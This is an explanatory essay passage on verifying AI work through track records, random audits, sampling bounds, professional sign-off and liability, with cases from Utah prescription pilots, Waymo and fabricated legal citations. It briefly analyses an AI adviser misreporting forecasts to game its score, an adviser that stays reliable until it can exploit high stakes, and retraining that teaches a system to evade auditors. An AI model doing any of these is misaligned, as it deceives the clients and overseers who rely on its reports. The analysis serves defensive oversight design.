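Scoring only the chosen option can also reward an AI adviser for misreporting its forecasts. For example, a developer might want its adviser to get the best possible Brier score, where lower is better, when the client's option A has a 50 percent chance of success and option B has 10 percent. If the adviser reports these figures truthfully, the client chooses A and the adviser's expected score is 0.25. If it instead reports 5 percent for A, the client chooses B, which will probably fail, and the expected score improves to 0.09.

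Making some decisions at random can remedy both problems. Suppose the client randomly picks a tenth of its decisions, settles each by a coin toss, and scores only the forecasts for those decisions. The adviser can then no longer influence which option counts toward its score. Honest reports give it an expected score of 0.17, the average for the two options, while reporting 5 percent for A worsens it to 0.27. In the company's case, if only trades on coin-toss decisions counted, shares should trade at $87.50 with a new chief executive and $80 with the old one, correctly showing an average gain of $7.50.

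Random choice would lead the client to take option B in 5 of every 100 such decisions and so to expect two fewer successes. The record would also build up slowly, because 440 scored decisions would require 4,400 in total. And the method works only if everyone believes that the client will follow the coin toss. Few boards would choose a chief executive by coin toss, and a government could hardly decide this way whether to go to war. Clients could limit the loss by tossing the coin only when the options seem almost equally good or are easy to reverse, but the record would then cover only those decisions.

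Strategic advice is easier to test in games. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what the alternative leads to. An AI system that confuses causes with correlations in the game will probably do so elsewhere. Success in the game is weaker evidence that a system gives good real-world advice, because Freeciv has fixed rules and far fewer ways for a plan to go wrong.

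### When a record stops applying

A new version of an AI system may perform better or worse than the old one. In the spring tournament, Metaculus gave many models the same instructions. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.32 points and the later GPT-5.2 averaged 8.62, although the uncertainty was too large to show a real decline. Rerunning the old questions on a new version isn't a reliable test, because its training data may include the answers. A user can keep the old version, which has an established record, or switch to a new one that may be better but has no live record.

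A forecaster's record also depends on the subject. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters, whose reputation rests on forecasting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI progress more than AI experts had. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers three AI tests on which language models did unexpectedly well. Superforecasters had given the results probabilities of 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 percent, while subject experts had given 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent. Conversely, Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who correctly predicted technical progress in AI have a much weaker record on the politics surrounding it.

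An average score can hide the errors that matter most. Paleka and colleagues describe a test with 50 evenly balanced questions and 50 about rare events that happen 5 percent of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but only guesses on the balanced questions scores 0.125, where lower is better. Another who knows only how often the rare events happen, but averages 0.15 on the balanced questions, scores about 0.10 overall. The second forecaster has the better record, but a city that wants warnings of deadly floods should hire the first. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a similar gap in real forecasts. Across about a million questions, collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

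A long record with no failures can limit the plausible failure rate under similar conditions, but it offers little protection against a producer that gains by being reliable until the stakes are high. Suppose that of 100 advisers, 50 are incompetent, 49 are reliable, and one gives good advice until a client trusts it with a decision worth exploiting. A long test eliminates the 50 incompetent advisers. The dishonest one passes, and its share of the group rises from one in 100 to one in 50.

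Clients can make cheating less profitable for an adviser. They can mix important questions with routine ones so that the adviser can't tell which answers the clients will act on, though this is hard when the question itself reveals the stakes. They can also keep each decision small compared with what the adviser would lose by being caught. An adviser that expects to earn $100,000 from future work has little reason to cheat for $1,000 but a strong reason to cheat for $1 million. The prospect of losing future work restrains a company that wants to stay in business, but it may not restrain an AI system that its developer is about to replace.

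## Acceptance sampling and random audits

A track record takes time to build, but a client who already has a large batch of outputs can have it audited now. An auditor closely examines a chosen part of the batch and draws conclusions about the rest. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to summarize 10,000 patient records. If a doctor needs ten minutes to compare a summary with its record, checking them all would take almost 1,700 hours, while checking 299 would take about 50.

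### The zero-failure rule

Let *p* be the share of summaries that contain a serious error. If a computer picks one at random, the chance that it is sound is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* random summaries are all sound is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1 percent and *n* is 299, this comes to 0.0495. So if 1 percent or more of the summaries were wrong, the doctor would have less than a 5 percent chance of finding no errors in 299 of them. Statisticians therefore say that 299 flawless items bound the error rate at 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. With 298 items, the chance would still be slightly above 5 percent.

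For small error rates, the number of flawless items needed is about 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Conversely, *n* flawless items bound the error rate at about 3/*n*, so a bound of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 items. The size of the batch hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so the hospital learns as much from 299 summaries whether it has 10,000 records or ten million.

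The 95 percent describes how the method performs over many uses, not the probability that this particular batch is good. A producer that submits 20 batches, each with 1 percent errors, has a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass.

A flawless sample also does not show which of the other summaries are wrong. Up to about 100 of the 10,000 could be, and a doctor treating a patient whose summary nobody checked knows only the general error rate. With a certificate, the doctor would know whether that particular summary was correct.

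Lawyers face this problem when a court orders a company to hand over all emails relevant to a lawsuit. Suppose an AI system sorts a million emails and marks 2,000 as relevant. To test the result, lawyers read 1,500 random emails from the other 998,000 and find nothing relevant. This bounds the share of relevant emails in that pile at about 0.2 percent, which is still almost 2,000 emails. The system may therefore have missed almost as many relevant emails as it found, and one of them might decide the case.

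The calculation also requires a random sample. If the producer chooses which summaries the doctor sees, or can guess which ones the doctor will check, a flawless sample shows little about the rest. The safest procedure is to draw the sample after the producer has delivered everything.

### Sampling plans that allow some errors

Rejecting a whole batch because of one error is often too strict. Even if only one summary in 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 299 will contain an error 26 percent of the time. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, who worked on telephone equipment at Bell Laboratories from the 1920s, developed plans that let a buyer accept a batch with a few defects. Manufacturers now use similar plans from the international standard ISO 2859. Under one of its plans for batches of 1,201 to 3,200 items, an inspector checks 125 items and accepts the batch if at most three are defective.

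An operating-characteristic curve shows how likely a plan is to accept a batch at each error rate. The table gives some points on the curves for the ISO plan and the zero-failure plan.

| True error rate | Accepts with at most 3 errors in 125 | Accepts with no errors in 299 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Over 99.9% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 99.6% | 22% |
| 1% | 96% | 5% |
| 2% | 76% | 0.2% |
| 3% | 48% | Under 0.1% |
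| 5% | 12% | Under 0.1% |

The ISO plan suits a buyer of screws who mainly wants to avoid returning good batches. It would accept about half of all batches in which 3 percent of the items are defective, which may be intolerable for patient records. A plan needs a larger sample to avoid both rejecting good batches and accepting bad ones, so someone has to decide how much each mistake matters.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

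In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne creams and other topical treatments to adults. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that physicians review its work in three stages. For the first 100 patients, they approve every prescription before it is issued. They then review every case after the prescription is issued, up to 500 patients, and after that they check only a sample.

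By the zero-failure rule, a flawless run of 100 prescriptions would bound the error rate at about 3 percent, and one of 500 at about 0.6 percent. Such runs are unlikely if reviewers count every disagreement as an error. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's earlier recommendations (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). If the agreement rate were exactly 96 percent, the chance of 100 agreements in a row would be less than 2 percent.

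The pilot's actual rule is more lenient. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports that the system can move to the next stage after 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. If physicians would disagree with the system 8 percent of the time in the long run, it would still have an 18 percent chance of reaching at least 95 agreements in 100 prescriptions. Five disagreements in 100 would give an upper bound of about 10 percent on the long-run disagreement rate.

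The condition about serious adverse events would probably miss a rare harm. If the treatment seriously harmed one patient in 10,000, a group of 500 patients would have a 95 percent chance of including no such case. Acne creams are a sensible place to start because serious harm is unlikely, but the evidence for that is decades of experience with the medicines, not the pilot.

The first 500 patients are also not a random sample of later ones. People who sign up early may be younger or have simpler cases. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*) that he hopes the program will one day accept patients from age 13, and the company is exploring birth control. A good record of treating acne in adults would be weak evidence of how well the program would treat younger patients or prescribe birth control.

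ABC News reports that in the third stage a physician will review 10 percent of prescriptions each month, while ASCO AI in Oncology describes a weekly sample. The number of prescriptions reviewed matters more than the percentage. If the system writes 2,000 prescriptions in a month and the physician finds no errors in a 10 percent sample, the upper bound on that month's error rate is 1.5 percent. If the system writes only 200, the bound is 14 percent. Physicians will also review every case with a side effect or an escalation to a clinician. This should uncover more problems than random sampling, but the company would have to exclude these cases from its estimate of the overall error rate because they are not typical.

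### Rare and grave failures

The number of flawless trials needed grows as the acceptable failure rate shrinks, so sampling is least useful for the worst failures. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, used the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* notes that these miles must be free of failures. After a single death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

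Showing that driverless cars are safer than human drivers takes even more miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20 percent improvement in the death rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that existing fleets would need decades or even centuries to drive such distances, so test drives alone could not show that a car was safe before it went on sale.

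One way around this is to count crashes instead of deaths, because crashes are more common. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested this and read from RAND's graph that 1 million miles would then be enough. Seat belts and airbags work no matter who is driving, so fewer crashes should normally mean fewer deaths, provided that driverless cars have the same mix of crashes as people. A car that avoided most minor bumps but occasionally failed to detect a pedestrian at high speed could crash rarely and still have a high death rate.

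Driverless fleets have since covered distances that seemed out of reach in 2016. Waymo reports that its cars drove more than 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It also reports that they had 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer causing serious injury or death. Its figures for the first 220.6 million miles imply about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with about 50 for human drivers. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be almost three times as high, but that would still be less than a fifth of the human rate.

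The comparison depends on how well the human figures match Waymo's. Waymo compares its cars with people driving on surface streets in the same areas and gives more weight to the places where its cars drive most, but it cannot yet adjust for the time of day. It also raises the human injury figures because people do not report an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 73 percent instead of 82 percent. The figures for serious injuries are not adjusted this way, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are. The crash reports are public, so other researchers can repeat the analysis.

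This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the average rate in the RAND report, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles, so even 270 million miles without a death would barely be enough to show that Waymo's death rate is below average. Waymo also reports deaths and serious injuries together. Most of the evidence came after the cars had started carrying passengers, so Kalra and Paddock were right that test drives would not settle the question beforehand.

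A user can reach a conclusion with fewer miles by starting from other evidence, such as engineering analysis. A researcher who has revisited the RAND problem argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, that this is more realistic because nobody would build such a car without taking precautions. Suppose engineers think there is a 90 percent chance that a car is ten times as safe as a human driver and a 10 percent chance that it is only equally safe. After 100 million miles without a death, the chance that it is only equally safe falls to 4 percent. If they had started with even odds, it would still be 27 percent. The researcher warns that the conclusion depends heavily on how much confidence was justified at the start.

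### Auditors who make mistakes

All these calculations assume that the auditor recognizes every error. If the hospital's doctor notices only 60 percent of the wrong summaries and finds none in a sample of 299, the 1 percent bound applies only to errors the doctor would notice. The bound on all errors is about 1.7 percent. To lower it to 1 percent, the doctor would have to check 498 summaries and find no errors.

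Auditors also raise false alarms. If *s* is the share of real errors that an auditor catches, *f* is the share of good items that the auditor wrongly flags, and *q* is the share of all items flagged, the corrected error rate is

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose the doctor flags 3 percent of the summaries, catches 60 percent of real errors and wrongly flags 1 percent of good summaries. The corrected error rate is (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.60 − 0.01), or about 3.4 percent. If the doctor never flagged a good summary, the same 3 percent flag rate would imply an error rate of 5 percent.

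The hospital can estimate *s* by planting known errors among the summaries, although planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. It can also have two doctors check the same summaries independently. Suppose the first finds 30 errors, the second finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The first doctor caught 12 of the second's 20, or 60 percent. This suggests that the first doctor's 30 errors are about 60 percent of the total, so there are about 50 errors, of which the two doctors found 38. The estimate will be too low if some errors are so subtle that both doctors tend to miss them.

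Utah's other prescription pilot, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, shows how much the result can depend on the rules for reviewers. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewals the system recommended. When a physician disagreed, a second one reviewed the case. In 97 percent of cases, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate.

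The 97 percent figure counts a renewal as wrong only if both physicians object. This removes many false alarms but also misses errors. If each physician independently recognizes 70 percent of bad renewals, both will object to only 49 percent of them. The 3 percent that both rejected could then mean that about 6 percent were bad. If some of the joint objections were mistaken, the share of bad renewals would be lower. Both physicians also relied on information the AI system had gathered. If it had failed to ask about another medicine, both might have missed the omission.

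Slides from the State of Utah report that clinicians agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. That is encouraging, but when experts often disagree with each other, a disagreement with the system doesn't show which side is wrong. The seriousness of each case is more informative. Doctronic rated the disagreements it had reported as minor-to-moderate risk at most, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

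Those ratings and the physicians' reviews come from the company that wants the pilot to succeed. Similarly, Fadul advises Nolla and is one of the physicians overseeing its pilot. Even an honest auditor with such ties may give borderline cases the benefit of the doubt. Utah has started an independent evaluation of the Doctronic pilot. For the acne pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets state-vetted outside auditors receive patient data without names.

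### Combining machine and human judgments

A second AI system could check all 10,000 summaries overnight, but it would make mistakes of its own. In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference, a method that uses a small number of human judgments to correct a large number of machine judgments. For an error rate, the estimate is

(share of all items that the machine flags) + (average of human verdict minus machine verdict on a random sample)

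where a verdict is 1 for a wrong item and 0 for a good one.

In the hospital's case, the machine flags 1,100 of the 10,000 summaries, or 11 percent. A doctor then checks a random 400 and finds 36 errors. The machine had flagged 34 of these, missed the other 2, and flagged 6 good summaries. The correction is (2 − 6) / 400, or −1 percent, so the estimated error rate is 10 percent.

The doctor's sample alone gives an estimate of 9 percent, with a margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points. The combined estimate has a margin of about 1.4 points. Without the machine, the doctor would have had to check more than 1,600 summaries to get the same precision.

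The gain depends on how often the machine and the doctor agree on individual summaries. Suppose another machine also flags 1,100 summaries, including 40 of the 400 the doctor checked, but misses 18 of the 36 errors the doctor found and flags 22 good summaries. The estimate is still 10 percent, but with a margin of error of 3.1 points, which is worse than with the doctor alone. Later versions of the method reduce this problem by giving less weight to a machine that predicts the human verdicts poorly.

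The method works even if the machine's errors are correlated with the producer's. If the two AI systems share a blind spot, the doctor's sample will show how often it occurs, and the estimate will allow for it. This makes the method safer than relying only on a panel of AI judges. But it treats the doctor's verdicts as the truth, so the estimate leaves out errors that the doctor also misses. The hospital would also need a new random sample if the next batch came from a different ward or a new version of either AI system. The result is only a rate, so it doesn't identify which summaries are wrong. The 1,100 flagged summaries are an obvious place to start looking, but some of the other 8,900 will be wrong too.

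### Producers who expect an audit

The error rate may itself depend on whether anyone is checking. A clinic is more likely to pad its bills if it thinks the insurer will never look. Economists call such a situation an inspection game. If *g* is what the clinic gains from padding a bill, *a* is the chance that the insurer audits that bill, and *F* is the total cost to the clinic if the auditors catch it, padding does not pay when

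*a* × *F* > *g*

For a gain of $100 and an audit rate of 1 percent, the penalty *F* has to exceed $10,000. If the auditors recognize only half of the padded bills they examine, it has to exceed $20,000.

If every clinic is honest, audits cost the insurer money and find nothing, so it is tempted to stop them, which makes padding profitable again. Suppose an audit costs $50 and the insurer recovers $1,000 for each padded bill it finds. Audits then pay for themselves only if at least 5 percent of bills are padded. In the equilibrium of this simple game, with *F* at $10,000, clinics pad 5 percent of their bills and the insurer audits 1 percent of them. Doubling *F* lets the insurer audit half as often, but if its own recoveries stay the same, clinics still pad 5 percent. The insurer can do better by publicly committing to an audit rate above 1 percent and keeping to it even when the audits find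 nothing.

Tax evidence suggests that the formula omits something important. The US tax authority audits fewer than 1 percent of individual returns, and the civil penalty for fraud is 75 percent of the unpaid tax. Someone who evades $1,000 of tax and faces a 1 percent chance of discovery has an expected cost of $17.50. Yet most people report most of their income, partly because employers and banks separately report wages and interest, so the tax authority would probably detect a false figure without an audit.

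In an experiment published in 2011, Henrik Kleven and colleagues worked with the Danish tax authority to test this on about 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them. Hardly anyone had misreported income that a third party also reported, but people had hidden a substantial share of the income that no one else reported. An audit, or a letter threatening one, led people to report more of this income the next year. The hospital could likewise compare every dose in a summary with the pharmacy's records automatically, and save the doctor's time for statements that no other record covers.

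The threat of an audit can also backfire. In Minnesota in 1995, the tax authority told a random group of taxpayers that it would closely examine their next returns. People with low and middle incomes reported more tax than a comparison group, but people with high incomes reported less. The researchers suggested that wealthy taxpayers may treat a return as an opening offer in a negotiation with the auditor.

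In medical billing, a small sample can have large consequences. Suppose Medicare, the US health program for older people, audits 100 of a clinic's 10,000 claims and finds that it overpaid by an average of $20 per claim. If the clinic repaid only the $2,000 in the sample, it would keep about $198,000. Auditors can apply the sample's result to all 10,000 claims, but they usually demand the lower end of a confidence interval to allow for chance. If the overpayments have a standard deviation of $40, this is about $14.90 per claim, or $149,000 in total. The clinic would still keep about $51,000, so repayment alone would not deter overbilling. US law therefore allows the government to recover three times its loss on knowingly false claims.

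Such penalties work only on someone who has something to lose. If a firm gains $50,000 by cheating and faces a 1 percent chance of discovery, *F* has to exceed $5 million. A firm that owns $1 million cannot pay that, so the auditors would have to raise the chance of discovery above 5 percent. The threat of personal liability or losing a license can have a similar effect to a fine on a physician who supervises an AI system.

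An AI system has no money or license to lose. A fine can still influence the company that runs it, which may test the system more carefully or withdraw it. The company can also retrain the system whenever auditors find an error, but changing its behavior this way does not necessarily mean that future audits will deter it. If auditors notice only 60 percent of errors, retraining may also teach the system to make more of the errors they miss. Deterrence is therefore a weak reason to trust the system itself. Even without deterrence, the statistical bounds still apply to a finished batch, as long as the system could not predict which outputs the auditors would examine and the auditors can recognize its errors.

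## Professional sign-off and institutional attestation

An attestation is a signed statement by an accountable person or body that an output met a stated standard of review. Unlike an AI system, the professional who signs for its work usually has a license that can be revoked. Suppose an AI system designs a steel platform for storing pallets above the loading area of a food bank's warehouse. The city will not issue a permit for the platform until a licensed engineer seals the drawings.

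The engineer's seal can give the food bank four things: an expert review, a person who has to answer for mistakes, money if the platform fails, and a record of who approved what. If the engineer seals the drawings without reading them, the food bank still has someone to hold responsible, an insurance policy and a complete file, but the platform is as likely to collapse as it was without the seal. Only the review directly checks whether the design is right. The threat of a lawsuit may make engineers review more carefully, but the food bank can't tell from the seal whether this one did.

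### What four professions promise

The table gives the usual position in the United States. Details vary by state.

| Signature | What the signer must have done | What can follow from an error |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's seal | Prepared the design or closely directed the work | Loss of license, claims for negligence |
| Auditor's opinion | Collected enough evidence, partly by sampling, to be reasonably sure that the accounts contain no major misstatement | Lawsuits from investors, fines, a ban on auditing |
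| Physician's signature | Taken the care that a competent physician would take with that patient | Malpractice claims, discipline by a medical board |
| Lawyer's signature on a court filing | Made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law | Court sanctions, professional discipline |

These signers promise that they followed a procedure, not that the output is correct. A mistake usually makes them liable only if they were careless. An auditor who did everything the standards require can still miss a well-hidden fraud.

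Signers don't always follow the procedure either. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates US auditors, found in its 2024 inspections that auditors had collected too little evidence to support their opinion in 39 percent of the audits it examined. The board tends to pick riskier audits, so the overall rate is probably lower. Accounts can also be accurate even if the audit was poor.

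Professionals who sign off on faulty work are penalized after the damage is done. In 1981 two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. The steel fabricator had proposed hanging the lower walkway from the upper one instead of from the ceiling, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The engineering firm approved drawings with this change without calculating whether the connections would hold. Missouri later revoked the licenses of Jack Gillum, who had sealed the structural plans, and of the project engineer, Daniel Duncan.

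### Professional rules on AI

Professional bodies have mostly applied existing professional duties to AI. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, allows lawyers to use generative AI but leaves them responsible for the result. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. The Federation of State Medical Boards took a similar position that year, holding physicians who choose to use AI responsible for how they respond to its recommendations.

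In 2024, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers considered the case of an engineer who had used AI-assisted drafting software and reviewed its designs only at a high level before sealing them. The client then found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board accepted the use of the software but judged the cursory review unethical.

For financial years starting on or after December 15, 2025, US audit rules require auditors to evaluate the reliability of the electronic information they feed into analysis tools. Firms may still know little about how well these tools work. In June 2025, Britain's Financial Reporting Council reported that the largest audit firms were not formally measuring how their automated tools affected audit quality.

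These rules are clear about who is responsible but much vaguer about how long a reasonable review takes. This matters when an AI system can produce a plausible 40-page document in a few hours.

### Fabricated court citations

Invented court citations are a good test of professional sign-off because a lawyer can catch them just by looking up each case in a legal database. Yet in 2023, two New York lawyers submitted a brief with six cases that ChatGPT had made up, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

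The problem has since become routine. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. It had more than 700 entries by the end of 2025, and during that year the rate rose from about two a week to two or three a day. Many entries involve people who represented themselves rather than lawyers. The database can't be used to measure how common the problem is, because it leaves out filings that lawyers checked properly and fabrications that no court noticed.

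When people share work, each can easily assume that someone else has checked it. In a 2025 California insurance case, *Lacey v. State Farm*, one lawyer used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who used it in a brief. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cited decisions did not exist. Michael Wilner, the retired judge overseeing the dispute, found the arguments persuasive enough to look up the cases, and ordered the firms to pay about $31,000. In an English case that year, a solicitor filed a document citing 45 authorities, 18 of which did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research by the client, who had used AI.

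*Position* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which specialized legal AI tools gave hallucinated answers to 17 to 34 percent of queries, even though they looked up sources. Some of those answers cited a real case that did not support the statement, a subtler error that takes longer to catch.

Liu and colleagues propose recording who validated which piece of an AI system's reasoning, with the evidence and the limits of the claim, so that later users can build on earlier checks. This would save a lot of repeated work. But if the first reviewer was wrong, everyone who relies on the record repeats the mistake, perhaps with more confidence because a senior engineer's name is on it.

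### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

The consulting firm Deloitte charged the Australian government about A$440,000 to review the system that penalizes welfare recipients for missing their obligations. After the government published the report in July 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

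In October Deloitte issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used GPT-4o. The new reference list had 127 items, down from 141. Deloitte refunded the last installment of its fee, about A$97,000, or 22 percent of the total.

The government maintained that the recommendations had not changed. Rudge replied that nobody could trust recommendations built on such a method. The refund only compensates the government for poor work and doesn't show whether the advice about welfare penalties is sound. To find that out, a reader would have to examine the reasoning again. Deloitte put its name on the report, but nobody at the firm caught the false references. An outsider found them by reading it.

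### Do professionals notice AI errors?

Careful people also miss machine errors, not just lawyers who never open the cited cases. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, either by following its wrong advice or by overlooking a problem because the system raised no alarm. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. When a computer aid failed to point out certain events, students who had the aid responded to 59 percent of them, compared with 97 percent for students without it.

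In a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues had 44 physicians, each with 20 hours of AI training, diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half received correct advice throughout, and the others received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The average diagnostic score was 84.9 percent with correct advice and 73.3 percent with the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

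Automation bias explains only part of this gap. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the difference may come from correct advice helping one group rather than wrong advice misleading the other. The errors were also unusually frequent, and physicians may be less watchful in a hospital where the AI system is wrong once a month.

Emely Rosbach and colleagues' 2025 study of 28 pathology specialists separates the two effects better. The specialists estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue images, first on their own and then after seeing an AI estimate. The AI improved their accuracy on average, but in 7 percent of cases they gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

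Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer therefore at least reveals any disagreement. But it means doing the whole task by hand, which most users hoped the AI would save them from.

### One reviewer and a growing pile

Suppose a hospital doctor has 300 minutes a day to approve AI-written patient summaries, 5 percent of which contain a serious error. At ten minutes per summary, the doctor can check 30 and catches 90 percent of the serious errors. Then the hospital extends the system to more wards, and the doctor still has to sign every summary. Assume the chance of catching an error is proportional to the time spent on the summary.

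| Summaries per day | Time for each | Errors | Errors caught | Errors signed | Error rate after sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 minutes | 1.5 | 1.35 | 0.15 | 0.5% |
| 120 | 2.5 minutes | 6 | 1.35 | 4.65 | 3.9% |
| 600 | 30 seconds | 30 | 1.35 | 28.65 | 4.8% |

The doctor catches 1.35 errors a day no matter how many summaries there are to sign. At 600 summaries, signing lowers the error rate only from 5 to 4.8 percent, though every summary carries a doctor's name. This estimate crudely assumes that the doctor catches errors in proportion to the time spent checking, when some errors are obvious at a glance and others take the full ten minutes to find. Even so, to solve the problem the hospital would have to hire 20 doctors, sign fewer summaries, or find a faster check that works.

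Something similar has already happened with simpler software. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program had flagged the claims, and the doctors signed off on the rejections in batches, too quickly to assess any patient's medical need. Cigna disputed the report and said the process was meant to speed up routine payments.

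When an error in an AI output causes harm, the person who signed off on the output is the obvious one to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and its makers, even if that person had little control over what happened.

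A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how responsibility can be shared. An Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software did not recognize her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the vehicle's own emergency braking. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Vasquez was clearly at fault, but people are bad at staying alert for hours in front of a machine that rarely needs help, and Uber had relied on one person to do so.

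### Liability and insurance

The best argument for signatures is that signers who have to pay for mistakes will check the work, charge more for risky work or refuse to sign. If three engineers in turn decline to seal the platform drawings, the food bank has reason to doubt the design. Catalini and colleagues, whose economic model of checking appeared earlier, expect the ability to take financial responsibility for an output to become more valuable as the output gets cheaper. They imagine companies selling AI work with a warranty.

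Liability makes checking financially worthwhile only if the expected loss from skipping the check exceeds the cost of doing it. Suppose a brief cites 30 cases, and a lawyer whose time is worth $300 an hour needs five minutes to look up each one. The check costs $750. If there is a 10 percent chance that AI invented a citation, and the court would notice half the time, a $5,000 fine has an expected cost of $250, so a purely selfish lawyer would skip the check. If getting caught would also drive away clients worth $50,000, the expected cost rises to $2,750, and the same lawyer would do the check.

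In July 2025 Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, wrote that fines were not deterring lawyers from submitting fabricated citations. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred the matter to the state bar.

Insurance can strengthen or weaken a signer's incentive to be careful. An insurer that must pay for errors has reason to demand tests before it sells a policy and to charge careless clients more. But a signer whose insurer covers every loss has less to lose. Insurers limit this problem by making the client pay part of each loss.

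Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that led to 10,000 losses at once. An engineer who misunderstands a rule might affect a few dozen buildings, while the same error in a popular design program could affect thousands before the first one fails.

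Rare errors weaken the incentive in another way. Suppose a signer approves 2,000 outputs a year, and one in 100,000 would cause a disaster. Someone who signs everything unread has an 82 percent chance of going ten years without a disaster. Such signers will look just as reliable as careful ones and can charge less. Catalini and colleagues add that companies may profit from using unverified AI if they keep the gains and others bear most of the losses. They want liability rules to make companies pay for rare disasters too.

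Liability also can't give signers expertise they lack. A physician who doesn't understand how an AI system reached a treatment plan can reject the plan or risk approving it, but a larger fine won't help the physician understand it. Relying on AI may also erode skills that signers once had. A 2025 study led by Krzysztof Budzyń examined colonoscopies that endoscopists in Poland performed without AI. The endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before their clinics introduced AI assistance and 22.4 percent afterward. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the decline.

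Insurers now both exclude AI errors and sell cover for them. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of policy, including professional liability. It applies to almost any use of AI. Many older policies don't mention AI, so whether they pay depends on how courts read them.

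Companies such as Munich Re and Armilla sell specialized insurance. Armilla's policy, first offered through Lloyd's of London in 2025, pays when an AI system performs worse than initially expected, not for every mistake. If a chatbot was right 95 percent of the time when the policy began, one wrong answer would not lead to a payment, but a fall to 85 percent might. A buyer of AI-assisted work who counts on compensation therefore needs to read the signer's policy.

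### Evaluators inside AI companies

Reviewing every output is so expensive that some organizations attest to the producer instead. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

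Evaluators used to test mainly finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do damage inside the company before release. It cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and nobody can test those by questioning the model.

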